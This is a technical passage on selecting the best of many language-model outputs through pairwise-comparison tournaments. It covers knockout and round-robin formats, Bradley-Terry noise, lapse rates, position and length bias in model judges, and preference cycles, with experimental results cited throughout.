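The tournament's format also affects the strongest player's chance of winning. Adler and colleagues show that when one player is stronger than the rest and the others are equal, the strong player is most likely to win in a balanced bracket, where every remaining player plays in each round after any preliminary matches, and least likely to win when each round has only one match. They conjecture that the same holds for arbitrary strengths.

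Strengthening a rival can even help the favourite. With four players of strengths 2, 1, 1 and 0.01, raising the weakest player's strength increases the strongest player's chance of winning very slightly, from 0.518858 to 0.518861, because the weakest player now sometimes eliminates a more dangerous rival.

### Majority votes within each match

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse knockouts with repeated comparisons for problems where every solution is either correct or incorrect. The program samples N solutions and pairs them at random. A language model compares each pair K times, and the solution it prefers more often advances, with ties broken at random. The procedure takes at most (K + 1) × N calls to the model, including those that generate the solutions.

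The guarantee needs two conditions. The model must produce a correct solution with some positive probability p_gen. In every comparison between a correct and an incorrect solution, it must also prefer the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which must exceed 1/2. Then

P(failure) ≤ (1 − p_gen)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

The first term is the chance that no sampled solution is correct. The second bounds the chance that a given correct solution loses to an incorrect one in any of the log₂ N rounds.

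Suppose that a tenth of solutions are correct, that N is 64 and that the model picks the correct solution 70% of the time. The first term is about 0.1%. Bringing the whole bound below 1% takes 82 comparisons per match, or 5,166 in all. It takes 21 per match if the model is right 90% of the time, and about 1,300 if it is right 55% of the time.

A second theorem covers the case where K stays fixed and only N grows. Let p be the share of correct solutions in one round. A random pair contains one correct and one incorrect solution with probability 2p(1 − p). A coin toss between them would leave the expected share unchanged, while a judge that is right with probability q raises it to

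p + (2q − 1) × p(1 − p).

If 10% of the solutions are correct at the start and q = 0.7, with a single comparison per match, the share of correct solutions reaches 50% after six rounds and 94% after twelve. The winner of a knockout is therefore correct half the time with 64 solutions and 94% of the time with 4,096. Chen and colleagues point out that majority voting over the solutions' final answers has no such guarantee. If 45% of the samples give the right answer and 46% give the same wrong answer, the vote almost always picks the wrong one when there are many samples.

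### Near-ties and graded quality

The second condition suits problems with an answer key better than letters. If a developer sets a reward threshold for acceptable letters and quality varies continuously, the language model can write letters just above and just below the threshold. When the judge compares one of each, it is right barely more than half the time, so no value of p_comp above 1/2 holds for every pair.

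Counting only the best letter in the batch as correct avoids this difficulty, because under Bradley-Terry the best letter beats every other one more than half the time. But it beats the runner-up in only 51.5% of comparisons, so the bound requires roughly 8,700 comparisons per match, or about 545,000 in total, to keep the failure rate below 10%. The bound is conservative because it assumes every opponent is as strong as the runner-up.

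The loss in quality is much easier to control. If the best letter loses a near-tie, the letter that beat it is still in the bracket and is almost as good. Repeating comparisons makes large upsets rare, so the best remaining letter can get only slightly worse from one round to the next.

The table applies this to the 64 letters, with rewards spread evenly over 4 logits. All the figures are approximate, and the row for repeated comparisons assumes that the verdicts are independent.

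| Method | Judgements | Best letter returned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice under Luce's rule | 1 | 6% | 0.88 logits |
| Knockout, one comparison per match | 63 | 12% | 0.36 logits |
| Round robin | 2,016 | 25% | 0.17 logits |
| Knockout, 31 comparisons per match | 1,953 | about a third | 0.09 logits |

The knockout with majority votes beats the round robin on both tests with about the same number of comparisons. A round robin compares every weak letter with 63 others, while a knockout drops a letter as soon as it loses, so a larger share of its comparisons involve strong letters.

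Repeating a comparison does not help when a language model reliably prefers a wrong solution to a correct one, because its chance of being right on that pair is below 1/2.

Chen and colleagues propose a second procedure, a league, that tolerates some errors of this kind. It compares each solution with K randomly chosen opponents and returns the one with the highest win rate. A correct solution can lose to a particular wrong one and still be returned, as long as its win rate against the language model's solutions in general is higher than that of every incorrect solution. The guarantee requires a margin Δ between those win rates. For a target failure rate of 1%, it requires about 1,200 solutions and 1,200 comparisons for each, even when the margin is 30 percentage points. The league would still fail if the judge preferred a wrong solution to most of its opponents.

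### Experiments with pairwise judges

Most experiments with knockouts use mathematics or multiple-choice problems, where researchers can check the answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *PairJudge RM*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read two solutions, reason about both in writing and label each one correct or incorrect. The training examples came from 2.2 million judgements by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both labels were right in 1.3 million of these, and the researchers kept 432,000 of those after further filtering.

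Their knockout differs from the standard one because the judge labels each solution correct or incorrect instead of stating a preference. The program pairs only solutions with different final answers. If the judge labels both solutions correct, one advances at random, and if it labels both incorrect, both drop out. The tournament ends early once all remaining solutions have the same final answer.

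On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a single solution from Llama-3.1-8B was correct 42.0% of the time. The knockout reached 61.0% with 16 solutions per problem and 65.6% with 64. With 64 solutions, majority voting reached 58.8%, and the best of eight other reward models reached 56.2%. Accuracy with most of the other reward models stayed flat or declined as the number of solutions grew.

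The advantage was smaller on the harder problems of Olympiad Bench. The knockout averaged 33.9% over three generating models and three batch sizes, and majority voting averaged 32.8%. Liu and colleagues state that their method consistently beats the baselines, but majority voting did better in two cases, with 16 solutions from Llama-3.1-70B (35.6% against 33.9%) and with 32 from Qwen-2.5-7B (40.7% against 40.2%).

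These results do not isolate the effect of comparing in pairs, because the new judge also writes out its reasoning before it decides, whereas the reward models it was tested against produce scores directly. One of those models also read solutions in pairs, without written reasoning, and it had the lowest average of the reward models on MATH-500 (62.4%), so pairing alone evidently did not produce the gain.

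Results from *Reward Reasoning Model* also suggest that written reasoning helps judges choose. Its judges reason at length about two responses and must choose one. The developers trained them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. In knockouts among 32 responses, the 32-billion-parameter judge selected a correct response 77.4% of the time, averaged over three benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which scores each response separately, did so 55.8% of the time. Taking the majority of five judgements per match raised the judge's accuracy to 79.7%.

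The same researchers trained a second judge on the same pairs but had it answer without reasoning first. On the reasoning problems of RewardBench, a standard test of pairwise accuracy, this second judge was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the judge that reasoned.

Guan and Du use a panel of up to five prompts to decide each knockout match. Each prompt asks a language model to compare the two candidates on one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. The program runs each prompt with the candidates in both orders to offset position bias.

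The aspect panel solved 82.7% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) when GPT-5.2 generated eight candidates per problem and GPT-5-mini judged them. The figure was 69.3% for a knockout that asked the judge five times which solution was better. Repeated answers to the same prompt tend to share their errors.

Another baseline used the same aspect prompts to approve or reject each solution separately, then returned the one with the most approvals. It solved 78.0% of the AIME problems, well above the generic knockout. Across two generating models and five types of task, separate approvals beat the five-vote generic knockout in nine of ten cases. The aspect panel, which combined aspect prompts with pairwise comparisons, beat both methods in all ten. In these experiments, asking specific questions mattered at least as much as asking for comparisons.

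### Whether the extra comparisons pay off

For n candidates, a round robin needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is n/2 times the n − 1 that a knockout needs. Two of the experiments ran both formats with the same judge on eight candidates.

| Experiment | Knockout, 7 comparisons | Round robin, 28 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 7B judge, mathematics | 88.2% | 88.5% |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B judge, mathematics | 90.0% | 90.3% |
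| Guan and Du, chess moves | 70.0% | 75.7% |

In the mathematics experiments, the round robin made four times as many comparisons as the knockout and gained only 0.3 percentage points. Its advantage was larger on the chess task, where the language model had to complete the last move of a game with a legal destination square. A single candidate was right 57.3% of the time. No selector could exceed 80%, because for 20% of the problems none of the model's eight candidates was right. The knockout achieved 56% of the possible gain between those two figures, and the round robin achieved 81%.

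Guan and Du conclude that single elimination captures most of the available signal. It recovered 56% of the possible gain, only slightly more than half, and the round robin recovered another quarter. The difference between the two tasks is probably due to the number of correct candidates, since a lone correct candidate has to win all three of its matches. On the chess task, their panel preferred the correct candidate in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. At that rate, a lone correct candidate would survive three rounds about 68% of the time.

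Formats between the two extremes gained little. Double elimination, which drops a candidate only after its second defeat, needs 14 or 15 comparisons and scored 72.3% on the same task. A Swiss tournament, which pairs candidates with similar records over three rounds, needs 12 and scored 70.3%.

Guan and Du also tested a chess task with graded quality, where a chess engine rates each move in units of a pawn. Starting from GPT-5.2's candidates, single elimination selected moves worth 1.98 pawns on average, the Swiss format 1.94 and double elimination 1.91. Redrawing the single-elimination bracket gave averages from 1.98 to 2.10, so the differences between formats are too small to rank them. The results fit the expectation that choosing wrongly between nearly equal candidates does little harm when quality is graded.

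### When separate scores do better

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found that scoring each response separately can beat both tournament formats. They took 29 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and had OpenAI's o3 write 16 proofs for each. Human experts then graded all 464 proofs from 0 to 7.

The automatic scorer, also based on o3, read one proof at a time together with a reference solution and a marking scheme. It graded each proof five times and took the median. The proofs it selected from batches of 16 averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the proofs the experts rated best in each batch. A simpler scorer that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48 points, partly because it could not rank the proofs within either group. The first scorer did better than both the round robin and the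 knockout at every batch size tested, although both tournaments clearly beat a random pick.

Scoring 16 proofs separately, five times each, takes 80 calls, fewer than the 120 comparisons for the round robin but more than the 15 for one knockout.

This result is weaker evidence against pairwise comparison if the pairwise judges didn't have the same reference solutions and marking schemes as the scorer. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to a strong scorer with rich context. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, their scorer selected noticeably worse proofs. In a separate test on 435 proofs, removing both raised the scorer's average error from 0.96 to 1.68 points, and it overrated weak proofs (0 to 2 points from experts) by an average of 1.7 points.

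The other experiments compared pairwise judges with scorers that had no marking scheme. Without one, a pairwise judge can still compare one response with the other, but a scorer lacks the fixed standard that a scheme would provide. A user who asks for a letter about a broken boiler supplies neither a reference letter nor a marking scheme, so the developer would have to write suitable criteria before separate scoring could have that advantage.

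## Comparison errors that do not follow the Bradley-Terry curve

Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on the quality gap and falls towards zero as the gap grows. Experiments with simulated raters often assume both. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a simulated rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap multiplied by β, which represents how careful the rater is. The labels are random at β = 0 and become perfect as β grows. Testing these two assumptions requires data from real raters and real model judges.

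### Agreement and the size of the gap

Nobody observes the true gap between two responses, so researchers use the strength of a rater's stated preference instead. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. People who had called a response "much better" preferred it again 73.9% of the time (46 comparisons), compared with 58.6% for "slightly better" (29 comparisons). Even among the strong preferences, about a quarter were not repeated. A change to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, so not every change was a reversal. The groups are small, but the difference between them is in the direction that Bradley-Terry predicts.

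Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) report much higher figures in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people compare the same two responses and grade the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They hid one person's verdict and kept the cases where all the others agreed on the better response. When the others' average preference strength was 1.5 or less, the hidden verdict matched theirs in 96.35% of 3,236 cases. When it was above 1.5, the hidden verdict matched in all 3,929 cases.

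Taken at face value, this puts the lapse rate (the probability of a wrong verdict no matter how large the gap) below about 0.1%. But the other raters agreed in 2,467 of the 2,559 records, far more often than in other studies, which suggests that someone may have removed disputed comparisons before the dataset's release. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the perfect scores do not imply universal agreement.

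Model judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, found that a model judge matched 72.4% of 2,990 decisive human preferences. The judge matched more often when its scores were further apart. Two people agreed on 59.1% of 154 pairs, although that figure may count it as a disagreement when one person called a tie and the other chose a winner.

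In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the judge gpt-6-luna agreed with one author on 74.0% of comparisons and with another on 73.0%, while the two authors agreed with each other on about 70%. Where the authors agreed, the judge picked their answer in 119 of 142 cases (83.8%). Two people can agree by chance on a close pair, so the other 16% is not a lapse rate. A second model judge agreed with gpt-6-luna on 81.4% of comparisons, so the two judges may share tendencies that the two authors do not.

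A judge's consistency is a poor measure of the quality gap. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 deliberately close pairs and repeated each comparison 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, but the rate varied widely between questions. Each judge was unstable on eight questions, with more than 20% of verdicts in the minority, and never changed its verdict on eight or ten others, depending on the judge. Under Bradley-Terry, 50 identical verdicts would point to a lead of at least about 2.8 logits. Yet when the same judges scored the responses separately, the average difference was under 0.4 points out of 10. Rewording the prompt also changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, which should not happen if only the quality gap matters.

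These studies support the claim that errors become rarer as the gap grows. None measures whether errors vanish, because that would require many verdicts on pairs with a known, very large gap. Careless verdicts do occur in raw data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

### The order and length of the responses

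The second claim clearly fails for many model judges, because their verdicts depend on which response comes first. Human annotators may not have this problem. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no bias among them towards the first or the second response (p = 0.593).

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) had four judges compare pairs of responses in both orders. The winner changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first response with probability q would change its answer with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never below 50%. Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 88%. Rates below 50%, such as Qwen's, could come from ordinary noise on close pairs or from a milder bias.

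The direction of the bias can differ between studies of the same model. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which compared summaries, it chose the second position in both orders in 273 of the 329 pairs where it showed a bias. Claude-Haiku-4.5 did so in 794 of 908. *BayesJudge* fitted position effects of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where negative values favour the second response. If these values are in logits, Claude-Haiku-4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 91% of the time.

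Judging each pair in both orders separates position bias from preference. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes verdicts from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). Suppose a judge gives +2 when a letter is in slot A and +1 when it is in slot B. Half the difference, 0.5, is the preference for the letter, and half the sum, 1.5, is the bias towards slot A.

Averaging over both presentation orders preserves the true ranking of the responses, because each response benefits equally from the position bias, but it flattens the curve. With a position effect of 2.35 logits, a response that is better by 1 logit wins 97% of comparisons in the favoured position and 21% in the other. It wins 59% on average, compared with 73% without the bias, so the selector needs more comparisons to find it.

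A preference for longer responses is worse, because it can change the order without being detectable from the comparisons. If a judge adds a fixed bonus to the reward for every hundred words, its verdicts still follow a Bradley-Terry curve exactly, but the curve now depends on the difference in reward plus bonus. The best-scoring response is therefore the one with the highest sum of the two. For the 64 letters with rewards spread evenly over 4 logits, neighbours are about 0.06 logits apart, so a bonus of 0.1 logits is enough to put a longer letter ahead of a slightly better one.

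*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that comparisons alone cannot separate a judge's preferences for presentation from the quality of the responses, so any correction needs an outside assumption or extra labels. Of the fifteen model judges in the paper, the cheap ones strongly preferred longer responses and the frontier ones showed no preference for length. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge for this bias.

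Noise may also depend on the prompt. Khorasani and colleagues divide the reward gap by a scale that varies between prompts, so the same gap is harder to detect when the request is unclear. The scale is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cannot change which response is best. Training with a learned scale beat training with a constant one in 57.69% of comparisons on 800 prompts, but the researchers do not claim that the learned scale measures human noise.

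### Other comparison curves

Several models replace the Bradley-Terry curve but keep one reward per response. The oldest, published by Louis Thurstone in 1927, adds a Gaussian error instead of a Gumbel one to each response's reward in each comparison. A response whose reward is higher by d then wins with probability Φ(d / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the error.

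The table gives the chance that the worse response wins. The Thurstone curve is scaled to match Bradley-Terry at a lead of 1 logit.

| Lead in reward (logits) | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry with a 10% lapse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 10.5% |

With enough comparisons, Thurstone's model gives the same order as Bradley-Terry and changes only the spacing between scores, because the better response still wins more than half the time. With limited data the fitted orders can differ. In a full round robin, the Bradley-Terry order depends only on how many comparisons each response wins, while the Thurstone order also depends on which ones it wins. Vojnovic and Yun cite studies that found the two models about equally good in practice. This is unsurprising, because at that gap it takes more than a thousand comparisons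 to tell an upset rate of 4.7% from one of 3.2%.

Ties call for a different change. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, adapted a 1967 model by Rao and Kupper in which a response wins only if its lead, noise included, exceeds a threshold of α logits. The chance that i beats j becomes

P(i beats j) = V_i / (V_i + φV_j), with φ = exp(α),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Two equally good responses tie with probability (φ − 1) / (φ + 1). In *ReFigBench*, 30% of valid human verdicts expressed no decisive preference. Even if all the compared submissions had been equally good, α would have to be 0.62 logits to produce that many ties. Real gaps make ties rarer, so the threshold would have to be wider.

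Counting a tie as half a win keeps the responses in their true order. Dropping ties also keeps the order but exaggerates the gaps between them. If equally good responses tie 30% of the time, a Bradley-Terry fit to the remaining verdicts makes small gaps look about 30% larger than they are. Forcing a choice causes a different problem during training. Guo and colleagues give an example from a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 gave both responses a quality score of 8.5, but one is labeled "preferred". Ordinary training pushes their rewards apart, whereas training with a tie category leaves equal rewards unchanged.

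Raters can also grade the strength of a preference, as in HelpSteer3. The usual ordinal model adds noise to the reward gap and converts the result to a grade using fixed cutpoints, so a large positive value means "much better" and a small one means "slightly better". If the cutpoints are the same for every pair, the grades give more information about the size of reward gaps but do not change the true order of the responses.

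People seem to rate individual responses less consistently than they compare pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five judged images. All five agreed on 42.4% of pairs but gave identical ratings to only 5.7% of images. A five-level rating scale leaves more room for disagreement than a comparison with three possible outcomes, so the paper also converted the ratings into pairwise verdicts. At least four of the five then agreed on 52.7% of pairs, compared with 65.6% for direct comparison.

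If each response has its own distribution of grades, ranking by average grade can give a different order from ranking by pairwise wins. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict such a distribution, and calculates the chance that one response beats another by adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which its grade is higher. Bradley-Terry is the special case where all the distributions have the same Gumbel shape and differ only in location. Suppose that one letter always gets a 6, while another gets a 7 from 60% of readers and a 1 from the rest. The second letter wins 60% of comparisons, but its average grade is 4.6, so a selector that uses averages would return the first.

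A lapse rate λ puts a limit on how often even a much better response can win:

P(i beats j) = λ + (1 − 2λ) × V_i / (V_i + V_j).

A judge may decide by coin toss with probability 2λ and otherwise follow Bradley-Terry. The better response still wins more than half the time, so the true order is preserved, but the gaps between responses are distorted. With a lapse rate λ of 10%, a response that is 10 logits better wins about 90% of comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to that pair would estimate its lead as only 2.2 logits.

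### An unrestricted model of human choices

In *When Majority Voting Fails*, Sun and Dance (2012) tested Bradley-Terry against a model that gives every set of options its own winning probabilities, without deriving them from a strength for each option. In their main task, thirty online workers translated each of five Chinese idioms. More than 85% of the translations were wrong, including the most common translation of each idiom.

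Other workers then chose among six translations of one idiom, seeing two, three or four at a time. The researchers repeated this with six answers to each of three puzzles, giving 12 sets of choices in all. The unrestricted model fitted significantly better than Bradley-Terry in only one set. Bradley-Terry fitted the choices between two translations extremely well (p = 0.987), but there were only 155 comparisons over 15 pairs, and about ten per pair is too few to reveal a lapse rate of a few per cent.

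On all but one puzzle, no single set of strengths could explain the workers' choices among two, three and four options together. The workers favoured the correct translation when they saw two or four options, but not three. Pairwise verdicts, even ones that follow Bradley-Terry, may therefore be a poor guide to what a judge picks from a longer list. The workers favoured the right answer in only five of the 12 sets.

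Sun and Dance then compared three selection methods by simulation. They drew the winning probabilities from the range consistent with the translation data, once under each model. *Condorcet voting* compares every pair equally often. *Elimination selection* drops an option after a fixed number of losses, between 10 and 80. *Tournament selection* fills a new pool with the winners of random comparisons and repeats this until one option dominates the pool.

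With pairwise comparisons, elimination did better than both alternatives for the same number of comparisons, whichever model generated the choices. The unrestricted model made a visible difference mainly for tournament selection with four options at a time, which had a rather high error rate. That method sometimes draws the same option twice and so makes three-way comparisons, where the workers preferred a wrong translation. The paper is inconsistent about whether an error means missing the workers' favourite or missing the correct translation, so its comparison between methods is more useful than its error rates.

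Elimination also has a guarantee that does not depend on the Bradley-Terry curve. If the best option is less likely than any rival to lose a comparable match, by a margin δ, then elimination fails to select it from m options with probability at most m × exp(−δ²T/4), where T is the number of losses that eliminates an option. A lapse rate reduces δ, but the bound still holds.

### Lapses and heavy-tailed quality

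The league model of Ben-Naim and Hengartner is the extreme case of a lapse rate, because the lower-ranked team wins each game with the same probability q. Their motivation was sport, where upsets are common. In a century of baseball, the lower-ranked team won 44% of games. Because only rank matters in their model, about √n of the n teams can finish first in a single round robin, whatever the distribution of strengths.

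Here a knockout finds the best team more often than a round robin does, with far fewer matches. With 64 teams and q = 10%, the best team wins all six knockout rounds with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. In a round robin it finishes first about 40% of the time, by a Gaussian approximation. With 4,096 teams the figures are 28% and about 8%. But Ben-Naim and Hengartner point out that very weak champions are much more likely in a knockout, because their probability falls with rank only as a power law, rather than roughly like a Gaussian tail as in a round robin.

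Language model judges presumably lie between this model and Bradley-Terry, with errors that become rarer as the gap grows but never disappear. The effect of these errors depends on the tail of the strength distribution. It is mild when quality is bounded. Random variation in the totals is already of order √n, so lapses somewhat increase the number of potential winners but do not change its growth rate, n^(1 − α/2).

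Lapses matter more when strengths are heavy-tailed. Without lapses, the best response loses so few comparisons that luck hardly affects its total. A rough calculation for strengths with tail index a between 1 and 2 shows that lapses remove this advantage.

1. Every one of the best response's n comparisons can now go wrong with probability at least λ. Luck in its total is therefore about √(λ(1 − λ)n), which is of order √n.
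2. A strong response of strength V also loses about n/V comparisons because weaker responses sometimes beat it under Bradley-Terry. Strengths near the top are about n^(1/a), so the expected totals of the top responses differ by about n^(1 − 1/a).
3. For a below 2, that difference is smaller than √n. Any response with V above about √n is then a potential winner, because its n/V extra losses are no larger than the luck.
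4. The share of responses with strength above √n is n^(−a/2). Multiplying by n gives n^(1 − a/2) potential winners.

This is a heuristic extension of the argument for bounded quality, not a published theorem. The theorems of Chetrite and colleagues assume exact Bradley-Terry noise. For a = 1.5, the formula gives about 3 potential winners among 64 responses and 8 among 4,096, ignoring constant factors.

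At a = 1 the formula gives 8 of 64, which is too high because a response of rank k loses about k × ln(n/k) comparisons under Bradley-Terry, and the logarithm widens the gaps between the top responses' expected totals. With a lapse rate of 10%, only the best two of 64 responses have expected totals within one standard deviation of the best, and only the best four or five of 4,096.

When a < 1, the formula fails for another reason. The response of rank k loses at least half of its comparisons with the k − 1 responses above it, so it cannot be a potential winner if k is much larger than √n. The number of potential winners therefore levels off at about √n, as in the league model.

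Selection can be unreliable even with only two contenders. The next table gives the approximate chance that the runner-up finishes a round robin ahead of the best response. The batch is a typical one with a = 1, in which the best response is twice as strong as the runner-up, three times as strong as the third, and so on.

| Lapse rate | n = 64 | n = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 6% |
| 2% | 20% | 31% |
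| 10% | 29% | 42% |

A larger batch makes the result more reliable when there are no lapses, but less reliable when the lapse rate is only 2%, because the effect of chance then grows much faster than the best response's lead.

Missing the best response also loses more reward than it does when quality is bounded. In this batch the runner-up is 0.7 logits worse than the best, and the fourth response is 1.4 logits worse. By comparison, for 4,096 letters with rewards spread evenly over 4 logits, the average loss in a round robin without lapses was about 0.02 logits. When a is below 2, the loss can grow with batch size. The weakest potential winner has a strength of about √n when a is between 1 and 2, while the best has about n^(1/a), so the difference in reward is about (1/a − 1/2) × ln n.

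Lapses change the result most for Pareto rewards, which are the easiest case without them. With 4,096 responses and the Pareto rewards used earlier (exponent 3), the best response is on average 9.6 logits ahead of the runner-up. But with a lapse rate of 10%, its expected lead is only about one win, while the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of 27, so the runner-up gets more wins almost half the time. For Gaussian rewards, lapses delay the limit but don't change it, because the strengths have a thin enough tail for the best response's lead to eventually outgrow √n.

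Repeating comparisons makes independent lapses rarer: the majority of five verdicts reduces a lapse rate of 10% to about 0.9%.

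## Preferences that no single quality score can represent

Random lapses make the best response harder to find, but they don't change which response is best. More comparisons don't help, however, when preferences form a cycle in which every response loses to another, so that none is best. They also don't help when the response with the most wins has a lower average quality than another, which can happen when a minority of raters has much stronger preferences than the majority.

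### Cycles

Suppose three readers rank letters A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Each reader is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century, and a loop of majority preferences is now called a *Condorcet cycle*.

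No reward can reproduce the loop, since r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A is impossible. Bradley-Terry strengths fitted to these preferences must match each letter's share of wins, so for A

V_A / (V_A + V_B) + V_A / (V_A + V_C) = 2/3 + 1/3 = 1,

and likewise for B and C. Only equal strengths satisfy all three equations. The fitted model therefore gives the letters the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although the true figure is 67%. A selector that uses these scores chooses by its tie-break rule, or by whatever small errors training has left in the scores.

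Tournaments do no better. If the majority decides each comparison, every letter wins once in a round robin. In a knockout, the letter that sits out the first match always wins, because it beats whichever letter wins that match.

The scores differ if the cycle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. The average win rates are then 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. The fit ranks A first because of its large margin over B, even though most readers prefer C to A.

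### Condorcet winners

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of responses is exactly tied, some reward puts the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This is a weak requirement on the reward, which need not predict the size of any majority. They also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking all triples is enough to determine whether a cycle exists.

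A selector can still find a best response when some preferences form a cycle, provided there is a *Condorcet winner*, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats all three. The cycle rules out a full ranking, but a program that returns one response needs only the winner. Without a Condorcet winner, there is still a top group whose members each beat every response outside it, so the choice is arbitrary only within that group.

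Liu and colleagues also calculate how likely cycles and winners are. They assume that each of m raters ranks all n responses by repeated choices under Luce's rule, with strengths between fixed positive limits. For any fixed m of at least 3, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly like

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

which is 1/√n for three raters and 1/n for any even number. With three raters and equally strong responses, 64 letters have a Condorcet winner about a third of the time, and 4,096 letters about 4% of the time.

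The paper concludes from this that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but the cycles in the theorem come from polling a few raters about many responses. Under Luce's rule, the chance that a random rater prefers one response to another follows Bradley-Terry exactly, so the majority preferences of a large enough population would have no cycles unless some strengths were equal. The theorem's cycles are a good reason not to treat the majority verdict of three people as the truth, but they don't show that the population's preferences are cyclic.

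The paper also includes a simulation that is more relevant to large populations. It divided a population into six groups, one for each possible ranking of three responses, and drew the groups' shares at random. This produced a cycle about 6% of the time. Real opinions are not random draws, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### How often judges produce cycles

Most measured rates are for model judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare the outputs of three language models on each instruction in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. They did this for four groups of three models and averaged each verdict over both presentation orders. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested Llama 3 judges on two public preference datasets, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested three judges on long answers to questions.

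| Judge | Triples with inconsistent preferences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% | *LFQA-HP-1M* |

The rates are not strictly comparable because studies treat ties differently. *TrustJudge* (2025), for example, also counts a violation when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal but prefers one of A and C to the other. All of these judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026.

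Random errors alone can produce cycles. A judge that decides every pair by coin toss produces a cycle in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if three responses are spaced 1 logit apart and each pair is compared once, the verdicts form a cycle about 13% of the time. At a spacing of 1.6 logits, they do so about 5% of the time. Rates like those in the table could therefore come from noisy verdicts on responses that have a true order.

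Repeating the comparisons could tell the two explanations apart. Under Bradley-Terry, the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability

V_A V_B V_C / [(V_A + V_B)(V_B + V_C)(V_C + V_A)],

and so does the loop in the opposite direction. Noise should therefore produce both directions equally often, whereas a real cycle would favour one of them.

Several results suggest that many of the cycles are errors on close calls. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when all three models were similar in ability, and least often in two groups that contained a much weaker model. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds that close pairs account for most of the inconsistency, and cites a study that traced 85% to 90% of violations to ties. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combined several judges' comparisons of summaries, and its statistical model tended to rate judges with more cycles as less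 reliable (a correlation of 0.90).

Position bias explains part of the rest. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both orders of the responses led to 17% to 44% fewer violations than using a random order. But some cycles remained even on instructions where reversing the order changed none of the judge's three verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

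In a large batch, even a low rate produces many cycles. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) defines the rate for one document as the share of triples that are cyclic. The 64 letters form 41,664 triples, so a rate of 5% would mean about 2,100 cycles. Most would not involve the best letters, but some near-ties at the top would probably be cyclic.

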